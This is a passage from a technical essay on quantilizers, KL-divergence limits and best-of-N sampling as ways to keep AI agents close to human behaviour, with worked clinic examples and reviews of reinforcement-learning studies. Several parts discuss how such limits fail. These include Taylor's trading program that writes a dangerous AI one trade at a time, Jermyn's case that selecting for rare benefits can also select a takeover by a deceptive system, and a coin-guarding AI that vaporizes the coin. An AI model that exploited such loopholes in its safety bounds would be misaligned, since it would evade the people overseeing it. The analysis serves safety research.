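Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that the requests become rarer over time, though their bound on the number is very loose. With two possible actions, a starting weight of 1 in 1,000 for the correct hypothesis and α at 1 in 100,000, the bound would allow a request at every one of the first 10¹⁹ steps. The imitator asked far less often in their simulation, where a travel agent recommends restaurants to three demanding clients and the imitator starts with about half a million hypotheses about how she chooses.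 Each of the 20 runs had 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, and the imitator asked 487 times per run on average. No client ever left, although clients would have done so if there had been strong statistical evidence that the recommendations didn't follow their tastes.

Even an imitator that rarely asks for help at any one step is likely to ask at least once during a long enough plan. If the clinic's imitator asks with probability 0.1 at each step, it completes only about 1 in 194 fifty-step plans without help.

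The guarantee also requires the correct hypothesis to be on the list from the beginning, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda accept that this is infeasible in many settings. If every hypothesis overstates the probability of the same harmful action, so does the lowest estimate. The ideal version requires far too much computation. Cohen and colleagues, who recommend this imitator as a base distribution, say that nobody yet knows how to approximate it efficiently. Several separately trained models might stand in for the hypotheses, but they are reluctant to endorse that where a catastrophe is possible, unless a strong argument shows that the models cover every relevant possibility.

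*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a method that works with existing models. It keeps the risk below R times the average risk of the safest s models in a group, but gives no answer when the models agree too little.

### Selecting steps or whole plans

The 1/q limit applies to whatever the quantilizer selects, whether that is a whole plan or a single step. If it selects one step at a time, the 1/q factors multiply across the steps.

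In the version of the clinic where every manager takes the favourable option with probability 0.2 at each of the fifty steps, a quantilizer that keeps the best 20 per cent at each step always takes the favourable option, and so carries out the all-favourable plan with certainty. No option's probability rises by more than a factor of 5, but the plan's rises by a factor of 5⁵⁰, or about 10³⁵. A quantilizer that instead keeps the best 20 per cent of whole plans, ranked by their number of favourable steps, chooses mainly from plans with 13 or more. It averages about 14 favourable steps, compared with 10 for a manager, and the all-favourable plan remains almost impossible.

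Whether the larger ratio is dangerous depends on how the harms from each step combine. Suppose each favourable step requires half an hour of overtime from the same nurse. If the harm is simply the number of overtime hours, the step-by-step quantilizer causes 25 hours where a manager causes 5 on average, which is still within the 1/q limit of five times as much. But suppose the harm is that the nurse resigns if she works more than 20 hours of overtime. Managers' plans would make her resign about once in 10²⁰ times, and the whole-plan quantilizer's at most five times as often, but the step-by-step quantilizer's plan would always make her resign.

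Taylor gave an extreme example in which costs come only from the combination of actions. A trading program decides every minute whether to buy or sell one share, and a person would choose each with probability one half. Another computer happens to record these decisions as ones and zeros and, after a million decisions, runs the sequence as a program. By choosing when to buy, the trading program could write any program of that length, including a dangerous AI system, while at most doubling the probability of each decision. Taylor thought that selecting steps independently is usually safe, and used the example to show that its safety depends on an assumption about costs.

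A designer could keep the step-by-step method but filter less strictly at each step. To hold the ratio for the whole plan to 5, the quantilizer would have to keep the best 96.8 per cent at every step, because 0.968⁵⁰ is about 0.2. That raises the probability of a favourable step from 0.2 to only about 0.207, for an average of 10.3 favourable steps out of 50. Selecting whole plans gives an average of about 14 under the same limit.

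A manager following a whole plan, with all fifty steps fixed in advance, can't respond to what patients do. The quantilizer would have to select a *policy* instead, a rule for what to do in every situation that might come up. Carey uses "action" in this sense when he applies the theory to his games.

AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy developed an intermediate approach called *quantilal control*. It assumes that the environment has a finite number of possible states, that each state carries a fixed but unknown penalty, and that the total penalty is the sum over time, with later penalties counting for less. The agent limits how much more often it visits any state than the base policy would. Under these assumptions, a suitable policy needs to depend only on the current state, and a computer can find it efficiently.

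The protection depends on how the designer describes the states. If a state records the nurse's overtime so far, the agent can only rarely let it reach 25 hours, because managers rarely do. If a state records only today's waiting list, the agent has no such limit on overtime.

### Why a limit on KL divergence protects less

Because KL divergence is an average, a very large probability ratio adds little to it if the agent rarely takes the action. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), raising an event's probability from a tiny base value p to a larger but still small value s adds about s × ln(s/p) nats.

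Raising the probability of a harm from a base of one in a trillion to 1 in 100 requires a divergence of about 0.01 × ln(10¹⁰), or 0.23 nats (the exact figure is 0.22). A quantilizer's divergence is ln(1/q) when no action straddles the cutoff, so a quantilizer with the same divergence has a q of about 0.8 and can raise the harm's probability by a factor of only 1.25. The table extends the comparison to the budgets of 10 and 20 nats from the experiment with the silent teacher.

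| KL divergence from the base distribution | Highest probability of the harm under a quantilizer | Highest probability under a KL budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 nats | 1.25 in a trillion | 1 in 100 |
| 10 nats | 1 in 45 million | 39 in 100 |
| 20 nats | 1 in 2,000 | 74 in 100 |

The quantilizer's bound does not depend on a plan's absolute probability, but that probability does affect how much of a KL budget the plan uses. Kwa and colleagues searched for strings of text that a reward model would overrate. The best string they found had a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁸² under the language model Llama 2-chat. Producing it 1 per cent of the time would use 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03, so an agent would do better to use its budget in other ways. But this figure is for one exact string. A harm that an agent can bring about in trillions of different ways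 may use little of the budget, even if each way is astronomically improbable.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that a KL limit can fail completely when rewards are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. Suppose a reward of a million has a base probability of one in a trillion. Raising that probability to 1 in 100,000 adds 10 to the average reward but adds less than 0.0002 nats of KL divergence. If rewards of a billion, a trillion and so on become rarer at the same pace, the agent can add the same 10 with ever smaller divergence, or add far more within any fixed limit. A quantilizer can't raise the average of a non-negative reward above 1/q times its base average, by the same proof as for costs.

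The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared to be light-tailed, so this failure is more a possibility than an observed problem. The quantilizer's cap also doesn't ensure that high-scoring actions have high true value. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, including that errors are heavy-tailed and independent of true value, Kwa and colleagues showed that choosing only among actions that score above a threshold eventually yields no more true value than the base distribution as the threshold rises.

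A fixed penalty on KL divergence is safer than a budget if rewards are bounded. The optimal policy under a penalty of strength β multiplies each base probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this raises no probability by more than a factor of e^(1/β). *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) gives a general form of this bound. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, the same as for a quantilizer with q = 1/22,000. The probability of the one-in-a-trillion harm therefore stays below 1 in 45 million.

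*SAGE* (2026), a paper on long chains of reasoning, derives a related limit and treats it as an obstacle, because the penalty also keeps rare successes rare. Kwa and colleagues note that developers often adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target, which turns the penalty back into a cap on divergence. A drop in β to about 0.043 is enough for the agent to use 0.22 nats of divergence on the harm.

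Other measures of distance can be worse than KL divergence. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. An agent within 0.01 of the base distribution by this measure could, 1 per cent of the time, take an action that the base distribution never takes. As Cohen and colleagues point out, a finite KL divergence at least rules out such actions, and so does a quantilizer. This advantage is small for language models, which usually give every token some probability.

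None of these limits removes the difference between the model and people. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent and the human can each be arbitrarily close to the model while the agent's KL divergence from the human is infinite. This is possible because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the *triangle inequality*, the rule that going from one place to another through a third is never shorter than going directly.

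Suppose a manager would never cancel every appointment, but the model gives this action a probability of 1 in 1,000. The manager's divergence from the model is 0.001 nats. An agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model, but its divergence from the manager is infinite because it sometimes cancels every appointment.

Probability ratios do combine. An agent's ratio to the human is its ratio to the model times the model's ratio to the human, which is where the factor r/q came from. In the example, though, r is infinite, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could cancel every appointment with probability 0.1. Training does little to correct the error, because it scores the model only on what people did, and removing the error would lower the model's average surprisal by only 0.001 nats.

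## How improbable can a useful action be before a quantilizer stops finding it?

A quantilizer can find a useful action no matter how improbable that action is, provided that enough other actions would serve equally well. The *tail mass* of an action is the total base probability of all actions at least as good as it. The tail mass of a standard, such as "at least 25 favourable steps", is the total base probability of the actions that meet it.

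Suppose the utility function ranks every action that meets a standard above every action that doesn't. If the standard's tail mass T is at least q, a quantilizer is certain to meet it. If T is smaller than q, the quantilizer keeps all the actions that meet the standard, but they make up only a share T/q of what it keeps, so it meets the standard with probability T/q.

In the version of the clinic where every manager chooses the favourable option with probability 0.2 at each of the fifty steps, a specific plan with exactly 25 favourable steps has a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. But there are 126 trillion such plans, and plans with 25 or more favourable steps have a total probability of about 2 in a million.

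| Standard | Tail mass | Chance of meeting it at q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 15 favourable steps | 6.1% | 100% |
| At least 17 | 1.4% | 100% |
| At least 18 | 0.63% | 63% |
| At least 20 | 0.093% | 9.3% |
| At least 22 | 0.010% | 1.0% |
| At least 25 | 0.00021% | 0.021% |

Three-quarters of this quantilizer's plans have 17 or 18 favourable steps. The average is 18, compared with 10 for a manager. It reaches 25 about once in 4,800 tries, and would do so every time only if q were about 1 in 480,000. Lowering q also brings diminishing returns. Going from q = 1 to q = 0.01 adds eight favourable steps to the average, but going from 0.01 to 0.0001 adds only about four more.

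### Measuring selection in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky had already proposed a measure based on tail mass in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). He ranks the possible outcomes by preference and adds up the probability of every outcome at least as good as the one that occurred. The negative base-2 logarithm of that total is the optimization power in bits. If only one random draw in a million would do at least as well, the outcome scores about 20 bits.

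This score can be very different from surprisal. A particular plan with 25 favourable steps has a surprisal of 66 bits but scores only 19 bits of optimization, because many other plans are at least as good. The plan with no favourable steps has a surprisal of 16 bits but scores zero, because every plan is at least as good. For the all-favourable plan, both values are 116 bits, because no other plan is as good.

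Even an ordinary manager's plan scores above zero. If no two actions tie, the tail mass of an action drawn from the base distribution is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, which gives an average score of 1.44 bits. For an action chosen by a quantilizer, the tail mass is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and q, which raises the average score by exactly log₂(1/q) bits, or about 6.6 bits at q = 0.01.

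The score depends on the base distribution. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compared two ways to fill a file with 10 million binary digits. Making all the digits the same takes only a few lines of code, but it scores 9,999,999 bits because there are only two solutions. Making the file play as a pleasant song is much harder for a programmer, but it scores fewer bits because there are many more solutions. Yudkowsky answered that the first task is harder for someone guessing blindly. Under a human-imitation model the order would probably reverse, because people asked for identical digits would usually produce them.

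Another reader imagined an AI system whose only goal is to stop a coin from landing heads. It exerts about one bit of optimization even if it vaporizes the coin and then builds a structure around a star to power its checks that the coin is gone. A low number of bits therefore doesn't imply little harm. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 also adds one bit, but it protects people because it can at most double the probability of anything in its base distribution.

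### Is a quantilizer just an optimizer with a short output?

Some forum commenters argue that a quantilizer is practically equivalent to a perfect optimizer limited to log₂(1/q) bits of output. Researchers had already considered controlling an AI system by restricting its output and found this unsatisfactory, so these commenters conclude that quantilizers fail too.

Half of the equivalence holds for any base distribution. If plans sampled from the human-imitation model are put in a fixed, numbered list, about one in 100 belongs to the best 1 per cent, so the first such plan is usually among the first 300. An optimizer can identify that plan with a number of at most nine bits, so it needs only a couple of bits more than the quantilizer's 6.6 to do as well.

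The other half of the claim is that a quantilizer can match any optimizer with a short output. This requires every plan with a short description to have a fairly high base probability, as it would if random computer programs generated the plans. The clinic's model doesn't meet this condition. Suppose "take the favourable option every time" takes 40 bits to write down. An optimizer with 40 bits of output could specify the all-favourable plan, but a quantilizer with q = 2⁻⁴⁰ would average about 33 favourable steps.

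This gap may be smaller for a real imitation model, since it may overestimate simple behaviour in new situations, as Cohen and colleagues argue.

Replies to the argument also stressed the base distribution. If a robot receives random motor commands, it will almost always twitch on the floor, so q would have to be tiny for a quantilizer to make coffee with it. But if people steer the robot with a joystick and succeed half the time, a quantilizer that selects from the best quarter of their attempts should nearly always succeed. One commenter compared this quantilizer to an imitation of a human whose random choices depend on two bits from a superintelligence.

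I think this comparison helps the case for quantilizers. Two bits could be catastrophic as orders to a dangerous machine, but here they only select among things the imitated person might have done anyway. The argument correctly measures how much selection a quantilizer performs, but doesn't show that this much selection from human behaviour is unsafe. The commenter did note that the two designs could differ internally, and that one might be more likely to exploit a flaw in its own hardware.

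### Keeping the best of many samples

The simplest way to approximate a quantilizer is *best-of-N sampling*, which draws N actions from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest utility. With N = 1/q, the result is close to the exact quantilizer's. The best of 100 clinic plans averages 17.5 favourable steps, compared with 18.0 for the exact quantilizer.

By the earlier formula for repeated attempts, best-of-N sampling with N = 1/q meets a standard with tail mass q about 63 per cent of the time, whereas the exact quantilizer always does. Best-of-N sampling makes an action at most N times as probable as it was under the base distribution, because the action has only N chances to appear. The expected cost is therefore at most N times that of the base distribution.

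Suppose that a useful discovery has a tail mass of 1 in 10,000, the figure Google gave for AlphaGo's move 37. Drawing 10,000 samples finds it 63 per cent of the time, but the bound on expected harm is then 10,000 times looser than for imitation. A harm with a base probability of 1 in a million could therefore occur with a probability of up to 1 in 100.

If a plan needs two independent discoveries of this kind, its tail mass is 1 in 100 million, and we need 100 million samples for the same 63 per cent chance of finding it. The bound on the probability of the one-in-a-million harm then exceeds 1, so it no longer limits the risk.

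The search takes much less computation if someone can recognise the first discovery before looking for the second. They could draw 30,000 samples for each, 60,000 in total, and find both 90 per cent of the time. But each round of selection can raise probabilities by a factor of up to 30,000, and these factors multiply, so the probability of a complete plan could rise by a factor of up to 900 million. Searching in stages therefore doesn't tighten the guarantee.

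All of this assumes that the utility function scores a discovery higher than worthless plans. Suppose that 1 plan in 1,000 is worthless but scores higher than the discovery. A set of 10,000 samples will contain about ten of these plans, and the system will almost always return one of them.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that rarer targets demand a more accurate judge. They compare any method of selection with an ideal policy and measure how far that policy departs from the base distribution. If the ideal policy simply samples from the actions that meet a standard, their measure equals 1/T. In the worst case, every method falls short of the ideal policy's true reward by at least

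¼ × √(ε²/T),

where ε is the typical (root-mean-square) error of the reward model on samples from the base distribution. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, with ε = 0.01, the shortfall is 0.025 when T is 1 in 100 and 0.25 when T is 1 in 10,000. So an error that hardly matters for common actions can ruin the search for a rare one, and no amount of computation removes it.

Huang and colleagues found in experiments on school mathematics problems that the accuracy of best-of-N sampling rose and then fell as N grew. They designed an alternative that penalizes large probability ratios, and its accuracy did not fall in this way.

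### Do rare benefits and rare harms go together?

Jermyn considered a quantilizer more dangerous the more powerful it is than its model. In Jermyn's example, a model that imitates a good person is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve quantum chemistry. Selecting hard enough to get a solution to quantum chemistry may therefore also produce a takeover.

Let B be the tail mass of the benefit and H the base probability of the harm. To get the benefit reliably, q must be at most B, and when q = B, the probability of the harm is at most H/B.

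| Tail mass of the benefit | Base probability of the harm | Highest probability of the harm at q = B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1 (no protection) |

The guarantee may be useful even when the benefit and the harm are both extremely rare, as in the second row. It fails when the harm is about as probable as the benefit.

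With q = B, the quantilizer keeps exactly the actions that bring the benefit, so its chance of doing harm is the share of those actions that are also harmful. The disagreement is therefore about what share of the base distribution's ways of solving quantum chemistry involve seizing power. For a model of human chemists, that share should be tiny.

The share can change sharply with the standard. In the earlier overtime example, the clinic's nurse resigns if a plan has more than 40 favourable steps. Among managers' plans with at least 25 favourable steps, about 4 in a quadrillion would make her resign. If the clinic instead requires at least 41, every successful plan makes her resign.

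Jermyn's critics can also point out that a problem may have many solutions. If 100 separate methods each have a probability of one in a million, their tail mass is 1 in 10,000, and q can be 100 times larger than for a single method. But a catastrophe that can happen in many ways also has a higher base probability.

Experts also raise the tail mass. If one clinic manager in 10,000 is an expert, the tail mass of 25 favourable steps rises from 2 in a million to about 1 in 10,000. If the model imitates only experts, nearly every plan meets the standard and no selection is necessary. But greater skill may bring greater harm. Jermyn imagines a model playing a brilliant biologist whose beneficial technology also makes engineered pandemics more likely. Worse, a solution's most probable author may be an AI system, as with the request to eliminate the waiting list within a week. If that system is deceptive,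 most solutions could be dangerous and Jermyn's conclusion holds.

A reply to Jermyn was that quantilizers are meant to be safer than other optimizers when the imitated behaviour is safe and the task doesn't need much filtering. They were never meant to make imitation models safer. I find this persuasive for modest tasks, but it implies a limit on how much filtering the method can safely do.

Cohen and colleagues accept a similar limit for their own proposal, which keeps an agent close to an imitator that asks for help when unsure. They write that they have "no roadmap to A+ performance", only to performance that is decently superhuman and not catastrophic. They add that any method that prevents radically inhuman behaviour could limit what a superhuman system achieves.

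### What repeated sampling finds in language models

Researchers can use language models to estimate tail mass on many mathematics and programming problems, because a program can check the answers. They report *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model needs more attempts to solve a problem whose correct answers have a smaller tail mass.

We can then ask whether reinforcement learning finds answers that the base model (the model before this training) would practically never produce. These base models are poor substitutes for a record of human action because they were trained on fiction, code and program-generated text, and some on another AI system's worked solutions. Their results show how selection compares with further training, but not what people would do.

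Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. On the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, the base model solved almost every problem that the trained model solved.

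A model can also reach a correct answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest problems it had solved from a school mathematics test. For 24 of them, at least one sample contained a correct argument. The researchers acknowledge that random text would eventually contain the solution given an astronomical number of attempts, but they needed at most a few thousand.

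Later results on mathematics mostly agree. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model answered wrongly before training and correctly afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) separates the improvement in 20 trained models into three parts: finishing an answer before the token limit, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the base model had failed eight times out of eight. The third part, after subtracting the problems that only the base model solved, added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four problem sets. Eight failures are weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem, so this test should, if anything, overstate the number of new abilities. When Yang checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, 3.5 per cent held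 up.

Training may achieve much of its effect through a small number of choices. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, had a base model answer 120 AIME problems but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was at about 4 per cent of positions. These substitutions raised the success rate from 10.0 to 18.4 per cent, close to the trained model's 19.3. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, alone raised the rate to 13.2 per cent.

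A typical answer had about 250 substituted tokens. If each became only twice as probable, the exact answer would become about 10⁷⁵ times as probable, yet the chance of being correct less than doubled. The base model solved 30 per cent of the problems within 16 attempts, so best-of-16 sampling with a reliable checker would beat one attempt by the trained model and would make no answer more than 16 times as probable.

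Zhang and colleagues also tested the whole-answer sharpening that Karan and Du had found nearly as good as reinforcement learning. It raised scores by two to four percentage points on an easier mathematics test but didn't consistently improve them on AIME, at least with answers limited to 8,192 tokens. Making a model's more probable answers even more probable seems to help less when the correct answer is rare.

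### When training goes beyond the base model

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from tasks that reward several discoveries at once. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch on an artificial language in which it replaces strings of letters with shorter ones. They then gave it problems whose ordinary solutions exceeded its token limit and rewarded it only for the right final letter.

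Before this reinforcement learning, the model solved 17.5 per cent of the test problems within 1,024 attempts each, but none of the 32 hardest. It failed more than 32,000 times on those 32 problems, so their average tail mass was probably below 1 in 10,000. After training, the model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts.

The researchers could see how it did this because they could classify every step. The model first got better at the ordinary replacements and then began to combine them. For example, if the rules turned "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", it learned to turn "bae" directly into "a". It reused these shortcuts in later problems. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained an existing language model to simplify logical circuits.

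I think this explains how reinforcement learning can avoid the multiplication of improbabilities that makes best-of-N sampling impractical. If two discoveries each have a 1 in 10,000 chance, finding both together by chance takes 100 million samples. A model that finds the first on an easier problem can learn it, and then has to find only the second. But training may make the full solution far more than 10,000 times as probable as it was under the base model, which would put it outside the quantilizer's guarantee for any useful q.

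Other work also reports gains that repeated sampling doesn't match. According to Abdulsalam and colleagues, Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged training lets a model solve some problems that the base model could not solve even with extensive sampling. Yang's 20 models included a later version, ProRL v2. At the token limit used in training, all of its gain on physics came from finishing more answers. That weakens the claim for physics, but Yang took only eight samples per problem, too few to test the claim at the scale where Liu and colleagues made it.

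In competitive programming, *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) found that training a model to write solutions kept it ahead even at 256 attempts. Training it only to check solutions raised its first-attempt success rate from about 20 to 26 per cent, but that advantage was gone by 256 attempts. *KARL* (2026) describes search agents that learned to answer questions the base model had failed on every attempt.

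Reinforcement learning also has difficulty with rare successes. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a common method samples a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer fails, none is above average, so the reward provides no training signal. With eight answers per group and a tail mass of 1 in 10,000, only about 1 group in 1,250 contains a success.

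Cai and colleagues worked around this by adding a few worked solutions from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they chose 20 problems near the limit of what the model could solve in 256 attempts, trained it on the teacher's solutions, and resumed reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

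A designer could make useful actions more probable in the same way, by adding demonstrations that include them. For example, a model trained on Go games played since 2016 might give a move like move 37 a probability above 1 in 10,000, and a quantilizer could then find it without a smaller q. However, the quantilizer's guarantee would be relative to the new base distribution, so any harmful habits in the added demonstrations would count as normal behaviour.

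*Ring-Zero* (2026), a report on training a trillion-parameter model, takes the stricter view that knowledge from the original training forms a "rigid upper bound". *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens existing abilities but may unlock new ones near the limit of what a model can do. The survey's view fits the results better, since the artificial-language model acquired procedures it had almost never used.

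### Good answers that a model underrates

*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that predicting how many samples a task will need from a model's average surprisal can go badly wrong. The paper proposes measuring *coverage* instead, using answers from a source that performs well. The measure is the share of those answers to which the model gives less than 1/N of the probability that the source gives them. Chen and colleagues proved that best-of-N sampling can match the source when this share is small, and that on some tasks it must fail when the share is large.

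Suppose a good manager would merge the doctors' waiting lists half the time, but the model gives this a probability of 1 in 10,000. That probability is 5,000 times too low, so best-of-N sampling needs thousands of samples to find the action.

Average surprisal gives only a loose limit on how often the model badly underrates good answers. If the source's KL divergence from the model is 2 nats, the formula from Chen and colleagues guarantees only that the model underrates at most 34 per cent of good answers by a factor of 1,000 or more. In their experiments on finding paths through a network, the divergence kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse. The version with the lowest divergence could therefore need more samples than another version.

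In the same experiments, the divergence grew in proportion to the length of the answer, but coverage at the end of training barely changed with length. Best-of-N sampling can therefore still find a long plan even when small errors at each step add up to a large divergence.

Coverage is less informative about a single rare discovery. Suppose good managers make a certain valuable change once in 10,000 times, but the change never appeared in the model's training data and the model gives it a probability of zero. The divergence is infinite, but the share of underrated answers rises by only 0.01 percentage points. Best-of-N sampling would still do almost as well as those managers on average, but it would never find that change, no matter how many samples it drew.
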